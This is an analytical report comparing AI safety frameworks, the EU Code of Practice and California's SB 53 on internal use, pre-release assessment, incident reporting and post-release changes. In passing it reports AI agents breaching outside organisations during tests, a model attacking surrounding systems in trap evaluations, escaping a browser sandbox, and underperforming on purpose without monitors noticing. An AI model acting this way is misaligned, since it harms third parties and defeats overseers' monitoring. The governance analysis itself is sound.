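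The reviewer added "probably" because the text does not make clear whether OpenAI requires the safeguards against misalignment only if the model can also work autonomously for long periods. The last row is also surprising, because a model that speeds up AI research is especially likely to be used heavily inside the company, yet reaching High for self-improvement clearly triggers only security controls.

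*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticises the evidence OpenAI would accept. OpenAI might rely on a model's behaviour in tests, or even on how earlier models behaved. But a model trying to evade its safeguards could cause harm so rarely that it never did so during testing. OpenAI also doesn't specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work. The objection to the evidence is strong for a model capable of that kind of deception, but weaker for one that can't yet plan over long periods.

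The Frontier Governance Framework covers less internal use. OpenAI includes internal models only for the risk of a model circumventing oversight, and only "in some cases", which it does not specify. OpenAI may approve internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that someone decides, but not that staff must always wait for the decision.

The safety review in OpenAI's November post is stricter. If OpenAI added it to the Preparedness Framework, its gate for internal use would be more general than Google's.

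### California's rule on internal use

California's Senate Bill 53 addresses internal use more explicitly than the EU AI Act. The law counts a model as deployed only when a developer makes it available to a third party, but it has separate provisions for use inside the company. These provisions apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, ten times the EU's threshold.

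A large developer's published framework must describe how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. It must also describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses very similar wording.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. A regulator can therefore learn about a model that the company never releases, which the Code does not guarantee.

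Senate Bill 53 does not set a maximum level of risk, and a company can satisfy it with a fairly undemanding framework. But any promise the company makes in that framework about internal use becomes enforceable.

### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The AI agents involved were undergoing a test of their cyber abilities. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in the breach.

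The incident happened during testing, which the documents cover poorly. The Preparedness Framework's safeguards against misalignment apply to large-scale internal deployment, and a test is not clearly a deployment. The Frontier Governance Framework covers some internal models that might circumvent oversight, and includes procedures for responding to incidents. Measure 4.2 of the Code covers development, which ordinarily includes testing, but OpenAI could argue that the research exclusion applied to any model it had not yet released. The Code's separate duty to report serious incidents may also have applied.

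On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force at the time of the disclosure, requires the company to report relevant evidence about the behaviour of the models its Risk Reports cover. The internal model would need its own analysis only if its risks were significantly greater than those Anthropic had already analysed publicly. Neither requirement covers how Anthropic sets up its tests.

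OpenAI had earlier paused internal use of a long-horizon model, one that works on a task for a long time without help. The company's closest rule for this case is the Preparedness Framework's requirement for safeguards in large-scale internal deployment. Unless the exclusion applied, the Code would also have called for action before the use continued if OpenAI had found that the risks were no longer acceptable.

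The two breaches show that a test can be dangerous. To measure a model's full ability, the AI Office requires evaluators to have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. A model may therefore have fewer restrictions during testing than at any time after release. The Code calls for security measures during these evaluations, but their purpose is to protect the model, not to prevent harm the model might cause during a test. OpenAI's controls from August partly fill this gap by requiring monitoring of some evaluations that use tools.

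### Commissioning and deployment in the reference documents

Suppose the maker of the blade machine runs the first one in its own workshop for six months before selling any. IEC 61508 makes no exception for the maker's own workers or for a machine that will be sold later. The interlock must still be installed and validated (phases 12 and 13), and the independent assessment must happen before anyone could put a hand near the moving blade.

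Testing an unreleased model partly corresponds to validation, but AI developers mostly test in artificial settings, while IEC's engineers test the system where it will be used. Internal use corresponds to operation (phase 14), because people already depend on the system and it can already do harm. Under IEC's approach, the main assessment of a dangerous model would come before internal use and before any test that could affect outsiders. Measure 4.2 of the Code puts a decision at roughly that point, but the Code's firm deadline for the full assessment comes later.

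Deployment under ISO/IEC 5338 can mean moving a system into the developer's own offices, and the "deploy and use" phase in the NIST framework has no exception for a developer's own staff. A company that followed either document would therefore test a model before its staff relied on it, then test again before release if the public version was different or would be used in a different setting.

None of the three has or needs a separate phase for internal use before release, because they treat the first real use as deployment or operation, whoever the user is.

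### Grades for testing and internal use

The Code is graded on its text, and a signatory could still argue that the research exclusion removes the duty. Anthropic's grade is generous because the required analysis and the decisions based on it can come after use has begun. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework would be graded "covered" if it specified which internal models need approval.

| Document | What it requires for internal use | Decision | Grade |
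|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Published risk analysis if misalignment or research risks are significantly greater than before | Leadership decides on further plans; the next report reviews earlier decisions | Covered for those models, otherwise mentioned |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Probably safeguards against misalignment in large-scale use at High for cybersecurity; safeguards during development at Critical | Leadership decides whether the safeguards suffice | Covered at those levels, otherwise mentioned |
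| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Risk assessment "in some cases" | OpenAI may approve internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable | Mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Risk assessment before high-risk use at the research and misalignment levels, with a safety case at critical levels | A governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable | Covered for high-risk use, otherwise mentioned |
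| The Code | A finding that systemic risks are acceptable, but not clearly a full assessment | The provider may proceed with use only if they are | Covered |

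## The assessment before release

After release, people the developer doesn't know can use the model, and a developer that publishes the weights can't take them back. Most of the documents are therefore more specific about the assessment before release than about any earlier stage. They set out what the developer must test, who reviews the results and what happens if the results are bad.

### The Code's four steps

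A provider must complete a full systemic risk assessment before it places a model on the market. The AI Office's Code divides this assessment into four steps.

The provider first lists the risks its model could pose, starting from five broad types (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole). Every provider's list includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. The provider then writes scenarios for how each risk could come about.

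In the second step, analysis, the provider gathers background information such as records of past incidents, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and give the model the kinds of tools it will have when deployed. They also try to break the safeguards.

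The provider then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, the fourth step is to add safeguards and start again from the first step. Restarting there makes sense because a safeguard can cause new problems. The Code's example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour harder to spot later.

### The safety margin

The provider judges whether the model's risks are acceptable mainly by comparing them with the risk tiers in its framework. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, or users get round the safeguards.

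Suppose a company's third tier for cyberattacks begins at a 60% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and its new model scores 48%. The company thinks better testers might have got another 5 points out of the model, and that planned post-training could add 4. The adjusted score is 57%, so the model stays below the tier. If those estimates were 8 and 6 points, the adjusted score would be 62%, and the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. It could still release the model if its safeguards for that tier made the risk acceptable.

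The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a company could choose a much smaller one. OpenAI sometimes applies a margin differently, by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule that out.

### Independent evaluators and two exceptions

Outside evaluators must also test the model. The AI Office defines them as people or organisations with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. They need relevant expertise, secure systems and, if they will see confidential information, an agreement to protect it. The provider must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse what they type into the model without their permission.

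A provider can skip independent external evaluations if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if the provider searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. A provider that relies on a failed search must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

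Under the Code, the provider has to report whether and how outside evaluators' findings influenced its decision, but it does not have to follow their advice.

### Models similar to an earlier one

The rule on similarly safe models spares providers some work on minor releases. It applies to one risk at a time, so a model could qualify as similarly safe for biological weapons risk but not for cyberattack risk.

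The provider first needs a safe reference model. This can be one that has been through the full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The provider must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
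- The new model scores no higher on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

If a model qualifies, its provider does not need outside evaluators for that risk. The provider must still assess the risk in-house and decide whether it is acceptable. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

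Allowing minor increases could let them add up. If ten models in a row each scored 2% higher than the last, and each served as the reference for the next, the tenth would score about 22% higher than the original. The provider must still compare every model with its risk tiers, which should catch a large cumulative change, but outside evaluators might not see any of the ten models.

Using older models as references is also questionable. A model from early 2025 may never have had a full assessment, so being no worse than that model is weaker evidence of safety than the name "safe reference model" suggests.

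### The Model Report

In the Model Report, the provider explains its decision to the AI Office. Mainly, it must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, a company might state that its argument depends on the model refusing questions about dangerous pathogens, and would fail if someone published a reliable way to bypass the refusals. If one of these conditions later occurs, the provider must update the report.

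The evidence must be detailed enough for others to check. It includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. The provider also supplies the instructions it gives the model before each conversation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and an outline of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

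### A countdown to release

Suppose Company A wants to release a model and no public holidays fall in the months around the release date. It might plan as follows.

| Time | What happens | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nine weeks before | Company A opens a public call for outside evaluators | The Code's example of an early search: 20 business days |
| Five weeks before | In-house and outside evaluators start work | At least 20 business days, which the Code considers appropriate for most risks |
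| Two weeks before | Last day to confirm the safety framework | Fixed, unless the deadline set by notification came earlier |
| One week before | Evaluators finish; Company A decides and completes its report | Company A's own choice |
| Release day | Model Report due, or an interim version | Fixed |
| Three weeks after | Full report due, if Company A used the interim version | A delay of up to 15 business days |

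A bad result would come a week before the planned release. If Company A then needed two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, four weeks to repeat the evaluations and another week to decide, the release would be six weeks late. The company could save time by repeating only the tests that the new safeguards affect.

The AI Office accepts an interim report only from a provider it considers to be acting in good faith. The report contains the justification, the conditions under which that justification would fail, the account of the decision and any important changes in the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the evaluation results. The AI Office may therefore have Company A's conclusion for three weeks before it sees most of the evidence, while customers are already using the model. Company A can delay only the report and must still finish the assessment before release.

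The provider decides whether to release a model, without needing advance approval from the AI Office. Measure 4.2 allows it to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Code tries to protect that judgement from commercial pressure. One way to satisfy the Code's rules on responsibility includes assigning an executive who does not run research or product development to monitor how the company manages risk.

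### OpenAI's rule for High capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to an existing model if OpenAI changes how people can use it, for instance by publishing the weights, and the earlier reports no longer fit as a result.

OpenAI starts with automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed one, or needs deeper study, such as testing by human experts.

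Before release, a model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For each way the harm could happen, OpenAI chooses safeguards, a method of measuring how well they work, and a level they have to reach. The Safeguards Report describes them and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes, such as more limited access.

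The group's findings are not binding. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can act without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The company has promised not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards, but the person who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient is also responsible for the business.

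*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the text "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how much assurance OpenAI needs. This is a fair criticism of the published rule, although OpenAI does set a target for each safeguard case by case.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

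### The version for regulators

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes much the same process in terms closer to the Code's. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards. It documents why the risk is acceptable and when that reasoning might fail. OpenAI Ireland is the company's legal provider in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk there.

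The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model could therefore pose a risk that counts under the second framework but is too small for the first.

For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the top two of the three tiers closely match High and Critical. OpenAI's public summary of its framework includes no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them for all four risks on every provider's list. OpenAI may have set them in the full framework it gives the AI Office. It considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

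### Google DeepMind's safety case

If the full capability assessment shows that a model has reached no capability level, Google treats its risk as acceptable. If the model has reached one, an external release needs the same steps as high-risk internal use, including a safety case if that level is a Critical Capability Level. A negative finding by "the appropriate governance function" blocks the release. Google does not name the function or state how independent it is of the team that built the model.

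Google may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. To do so, the governance function must find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of the levels. The exception seems reasonable, since outside testers often need a model before the company can finish assessing it.

When judging the remaining risk, Google can consider how many people will have access to the model and whether other companies' models offer the same abilities with weaker safeguards. The second factor is similar to OpenAI's rule on competitors, but Google does not promise to announce when it has relied on this factor or to stay safer than the competitor. If several companies reasoned this way, each could use the others' weak safeguards to justify its own.

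### Anthropic's reports and system cards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, but the company produces its main written analysis, the Risk Report, on a schedule. If one report has a coverage date of 1 June and the next 1 December, a model released on 2 June could go six months without being covered by a Risk Report.

The public evidence at release is the system card, which developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. A system card covers one model or a small group of them, while a Risk Report assesses the overall danger from the company's models. The combination could work well if each card explained whether the new model changed the conclusions of the last Risk Report, but it constrains release less than the pledge Anthropic dropped in version 3.0.

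### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The most detailed public example of a release decision concerns OpenAI's Astra model, which the company released as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model was at the Critical level for cybersecurity and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

The capability finding was based on several kinds of test. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the host computer.

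OpenAI had to show that the safeguards worked against malicious users and against the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including automated classifiers, had to deal with the requests that the model didn't refuse. OpenAI also built traps based on the Hugging Face breach. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra did so in none.

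However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without the monitors noticing. This makes results that suggest low risk in other tests somewhat less reassuring, though it could not have hidden Astra's cyber ability, which OpenAI had already placed at the highest level. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

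OpenAI released Astra in stages. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work. It also used tools to monitor all external use of Astra for signs of misaligned behaviour, which required significant computation.

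The assessment clearly affected the release, since OpenAI delayed it, added safeguards and restricted access. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. In its announcement, OpenAI gave test results but no passing threshold, and did not identify who had made the decision. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was already rewriting, was little help because it details safeguards only up to the High level.

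The framework is less clear about a finished model that behaves badly. Suppose a successor to Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That result would not cross any threshold, because the thresholds concern ability. If the model had also reached the High or Critical threshold, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and the result would undermine one of the arguments the framework allows, that the model consistently follows instructions. For a model below High, the framework would not require OpenAI to hold back the release.

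### Validation without fixed requirements

The assessment before release corresponds to overall safety validation (phase 13) and functional safety assessment in IEC 61508. The assessors' options are acceptance, qualified acceptance and rejection, similar to those of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. In both cases the organisation responsible for the system makes the final decision. But the standard requires assessors to be more independent as the possible harm grows, up to coming from another organisation, while OpenAI's group remains internal however dangerous the model is. Under the Code, outsiders test the model but do not judge the provider's whole argument for release.

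ISO/IEC 5338 has separate processes for verification, validation and transition. Transition is the move into the setting where the system will work. The staged release of Astra combined transition with some further validation, because each new group of users could reveal problems before the next group got access. In the NIST framework, the assessment is part of "verify and validate", and the decision to deploy is part of the Manage function.

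Before anyone built the brake, IEC's engineers decided that the blade must stop within a second, so a brake that takes two seconds fails validation. No published requirement set what share of jailbreak attempts Astra had to refuse. OpenAI could compare Astra's 91.5% with Sol's 59%, which shows an improvement but not that 91.5% is good enough.

Developers rely on several substitutes for a requirement. A capability threshold can be set years ahead, but it shows only when a model needs protection, not how strong the protection has to be. Comparing the model with an earlier one or a competitor's product is easier, but a model that passes is only as safe as the one chosen for comparison. Writing a safety case for each model lets the developer consider its particular dangers, but the same people may then see the test results before choosing both the argument and the standard it has to meet.

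The Code comes closest to a requirement fixed beforehand, because the provider must describe and justify its criteria for acceptable risk in its framework. But the timing leaves a gap, since Company A in the countdown could confirm its framework three weeks after the evaluations began. Such a late confirmation is most likely for a model that crosses the compute threshold late in training. An established provider can also revise its criteria shortly before a release, though it must explain the change in a changelog and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. Requiring providers to fix their criteria before the final evaluations start would close most of the gap.

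### Grades for the assessment before release

| Document | What it requires before release | Who decides, and whether a negative finding binds | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Approval of relevant deployment decisions; the main risk analysis follows a calendar | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves; no fixed test result blocks a release | Mentioned |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Capability tests, and sufficient safeguards at High or above | The chief executive or a delegate; the advisory group's finding does not bind, but the board can reverse the decision | Covered |
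| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Capability tests, a judgement on the remaining risk and a written justification | OpenAI; it does not release a model whose remaining risk is too high | Covered |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Capability assessment, with a safety case at critical levels | An unnamed governance function; a negative finding blocks the release | Covered |
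| The Code | Full systemic risk assessment, usually with outside evaluators, and a Model Report | The provider; its own negative finding binds it | Covered |

Anthropic's grade is the most debatable. "Mentioned" seems more accurate than a higher grade because the policy's main risk analysis can come months after the release. However, the officer's approval is a decision, and a generous reader could count the tests in the system card as the activity it depends on.

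## Monitoring, incidents and changes after release

A pre-release assessment describes a model as it was during testing. Afterwards, the developer may retrain it, connect it to new tools or let it use more computation on each answer, and users may find ways around its safeguards that no tester tried. The Code and the companies' frameworks therefore call for developers to keep monitoring a released model and sometimes to reassess it. They differ most over changes that make a model more capable without new training.

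### Monitoring and outside evaluators

Under the Code, post-market monitoring starts when a model goes on the market and ends when the provider stops offering it. The provider gathers information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has, to judge whether the risks might have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The provider must also use best efforts to gather evidence for its forecasts of when it will reach the next risk tier.

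The AI Office's examples of suitable monitoring methods include collecting feedback from users, paying people who report flaws, searching known malware for signs of the model's use, and monitoring the hidden reasoning of models whose weights are not public. A provider that sells its own product built on the model, such as a chatbot, must monitor the model inside that product. Providers can learn much less about a model whose weights they have published, because copies running on other people's computers need not send any data back to them.

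Providers must also give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its written reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Testing the version with the fewest safeguards shows roughly what someone could do after getting past the protections. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate. Only similarly safe models are exempt from the access requirement. Failing to find evaluators can excuse a provider from outside evaluation before release, but not afterwards.

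The provider may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data or endanger the public. The provider can delay publication for at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the finding would materially increase the systemic risk.

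### When the Model Report needs an update

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for acceptable risk. The AI Office gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions under which the provider said its justification would fail has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.
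- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the assessment was materially inaccurate, or testing methods have improved materially.

Under the fourth example, a near miss at one developer could oblige a competitor to reopen its own assessment, because the Code's definition of a similar model isn't limited to the provider's own models.

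The deadline depends on who caused the change. A provider that deliberately changes a model must complete the full risk assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version on the market. For anything else, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. A provider must therefore finish both before it releases a model with an added web browser, but it can update the report later if thousands of customers connect the model to their own browsers. The provider must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it, and may send an interim version, as it can before release.

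A provider must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk the provider has identified.

Separately, the provider must review its framework every 12 months from the date a model goes on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework, or its own compliance with it, has become inadequate. The provider checks whether the framework's rules suit the models it expects to have over the next 12 months, and records any time it broke them and why. If it might break them again, it must write a plan to correct this. The Code requires the provider to send the AI Office any resulting update to the framework, but does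 not clearly require it to send the review itself.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code sets a deadline for an initial report according to the kind of harm.

| Deadline | What the model's involvement led to |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights, by an outsider or by the model itself |
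| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or an infringement of EU rules protecting fundamental rights |

The deadline for reporting a breach is shorter than for a death, perhaps because an attack in progress can spread to other systems. Each period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after it hears of the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, even without proof.

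The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis can follow. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The AI Office regards an incident as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks. A provider can therefore postpone the final report by leaving an incident open, but it has to keep sending updates. It must keep the records for at least five years.

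Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, have no reporting deadline of their own. They can still require the provider to update its Model Report, and the provider's report on a later incident must include any patterns of near misses that seem connected to that incident.

### Incidents before release

Signatories of the Code promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which begins at pre-training under the Commission's guidelines. Theft of the model's weights, one of the incidents they must report within five days, can happen before anyone outside the company has used the model. The Code's wording therefore supports a duty to report incidents before release.

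But the AI Act's definition takes precedence over the Code. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not require the system to be on the market. A model that exists only as a file of weights is probably not a system, but an agent with tools and software around it probably is, even during a test.

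A cyberattack is not one of the four kinds of harm on the Act's list, although it has a five-day deadline under the Code. On a strict reading, a breach counts as a serious incident only if it also causes a listed harm, for example by destroying property or exposing personal data in a way that infringes people's rights. A broader reading is also reasonable, because the strict one would make much of the five-day category redundant and the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk.

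The exclusions for research may remove the duty altogether. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase to mean planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent escaping from a closed test.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the breach was a serious incident under the Code, an initial report was due by 25 July. The argument for a duty to report is strongest if the agents ran on a version of a model already on the market, because the research exclusion then probably does not apply. For an entirely new model, the Act may not be enforceable across the "entire model lifecycle". A provider in doubt can report anyway, since under the Code a report is not an admission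 of wrongdoing.

### How the companies decide what to test again

OpenAI monitors released models with classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations. Its Frontier Governance Framework mentions two triggers for lighter tests after release: the launch of an updated model, and any reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have changed materially. OpenAI says only that it "may" run these tests "from time to time". They help it decide whether it needs more safeguards or an updated Model Report.

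OpenAI's grounds for updating a report are close to the Code's, but its examples omit new tools and extra inference compute. The examples it gives are further post-training, riskier uses or integrations, and serious incidents. Its six-month rule is also looser. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, while the Code also requires that the model's tendencies and affordances have not materially changed. OpenAI has signed the Code, so the stricter wording still applies to it, whatever its own summary says.

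OpenAI's incident response plan covers detection, investigation of the cause, containment and long-term repairs. Staff, users, regulators or the press can alert the company, which then works out whether the law requires a report. OpenAI's public text leaves the reporting deadlines to the law. The company reviews the whole framework at least every 12 months, counting from the dates the Californian law and the Code took effect.

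Google says that it "may" update a model's safety case if monitoring or an incident after release shows that the case's reasoning no longer holds, and that material updates go to the appropriate governance function for review. The framework doesn't set a deadline for this or require Google to restrict the model during the review. If a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to inform government authorities where this would help. Google reviews the framework at least once a year.

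Under Anthropic's policy, if a model changes between two Risk Reports, the company normally analyses the change in the next one. It must publish a separate analysis sooner if it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, but Anthropic decides both what "significantly" means and whether a model meets that standard.

The policy is more definite about changes to safeguards. Once a Risk Report has described a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep the safeguard as described or track and report noteworthy changes, usually in a later Risk Report. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. If Anthropic turned off a classifier for a month to fix a fault and the change was noteworthy, it would have to disclose this in the next report, but customers might not learn of it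 until months after the fault was fixed. The policy does not require Anthropic to report incidents to authorities and leaves such legal duties to separate documents.

### One change under all four documents

Suppose Company A released a model on 1 March. On 1 June, it wants to let the model browse the web, run code and use ten times as much computation on each answer, without changing the weights.

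Such a change can matter a great deal. If the model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, ten independent attempts give it a chance of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of succeeding at least once. Real attempts tend to fail for similar reasons, so the gain would usually be smaller. On the other hand, the new tools might let the model complete tasks that were impossible for it before.

The table shows how each document would apply to Company A. For Anthropic's document, the assumption is that the last Risk Report came out on 1 June with a coverage date in May.

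| Document | Clause that applies | Who must act | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Measure 7.6, which names new tools and more inference compute | The provider, through a full assessment and an updated Model Report | Before 1 June |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | The rule on changes to how people can use an existing model, if the earlier reports no longer fit | The Safety Advisory Group reviews; the chief executive or a delegate decides | Before the change goes live |
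| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Section 4, if the change materially undermines the case for acceptable risk | OpenAI, by assessing the risk and then updating its report | No date given; the six-month decision falls on 1 September |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Section 1.3.2, if the changed model counts as a later version | Google, and the governance function if the model has reached a capability level | Before external deployment if the clause applies; otherwise no date |
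| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Section 3.1 | Anthropic publishes an analysis; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports | On deployment if the model is significantly more capable; otherwise by 1 December |

Company A could argue under the Code that the change is immaterial, but a tenfold increase in compute and two powerful tools would make that difficult. If the new evaluations take 20 business days, they would have to start in early May. The exception for similarly safe models would probably not help, because the new tools and extra compute are likely to raise the model's scores.

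A company that plans ahead has less to do later, because it can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. If Company A had tested the model in February with the browser, the code tool and the larger compute budget, its original case might still hold in June. It would then need to complete only the six-month update on 1 September, provided that the model was still among its most capable.

Google's rule has the clearest gap because it ties the check for a material change in capability to the end of a post-training run, and in this case there is no such run. Google tries to allow for extra inference compute and supporting software in its original evaluations, which reduces the danger, but a tenfold increase may exceed what the testers assumed. OpenAI recognises the same problem when it treats any single measurement of capability as a lower bound, since better techniques may reveal more.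 Anthropic's rule depends on capability rather than training, so it could apply here, but it is unclear whether new settings for an old model count as publicly deploying a model.

### Operation and modification in the reference documents

If the owner of the blade machine adds an automatic feeder but leaves the motor and the interlock alone, this still counts as a modification under IEC 61508, because the equipment under control has changed. The formal request must describe the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it might affect. Engineers must then carry out an impact analysis that examines the hazards closely enough to show how much of the earlier work they have to repeat. The organisation can authorise the change only on the basis of that analysis. If the feeder affects functional safety, the engineers return to the earliest phase affected and repeat the phases that follow.

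The Code's rule for deliberate changes is similar, since the provider goes back to identifying risks and repeats the steps that follow before the changed model reaches customers. The main difference is that IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis first, to find out whether a change matters, whereas under the Code a provider starts a full assessment only once it has grounds to think the change is material. The lighter-touch evaluations could serve as an impact analysis if the provider made every change of tools or inference compute a trigger point for them.

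During operation, the standard calls for a record of when and why the interlock had to act, how it performed, and what faults maintenance staff found. If a safety function has to act every day, the hazard may be more common than the designers assumed. An AI developer could similarly count how often its classifiers block dangerous requests, to see whether such requests are more common than it assumed. Monitoring under the Code could include this count, but the Code doesn't specify it.

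The continuous validation and re-evaluation in ISO/IEC 5338 work well for gradual drift. Deliberate changes need testing in advance, which the standard covers in its maintenance and validation processes. NIST's framework calls for operation and monitoring plans that include incident response and change management. Under that framework, organisations should also tell affected communities about incidents and errors, while incident reports under the Code go to the authorities. Neither ISO/IEC 5338 nor NIST's framework sets a deadline in days.

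### The AI Office's first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to ask for technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told the outlet that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

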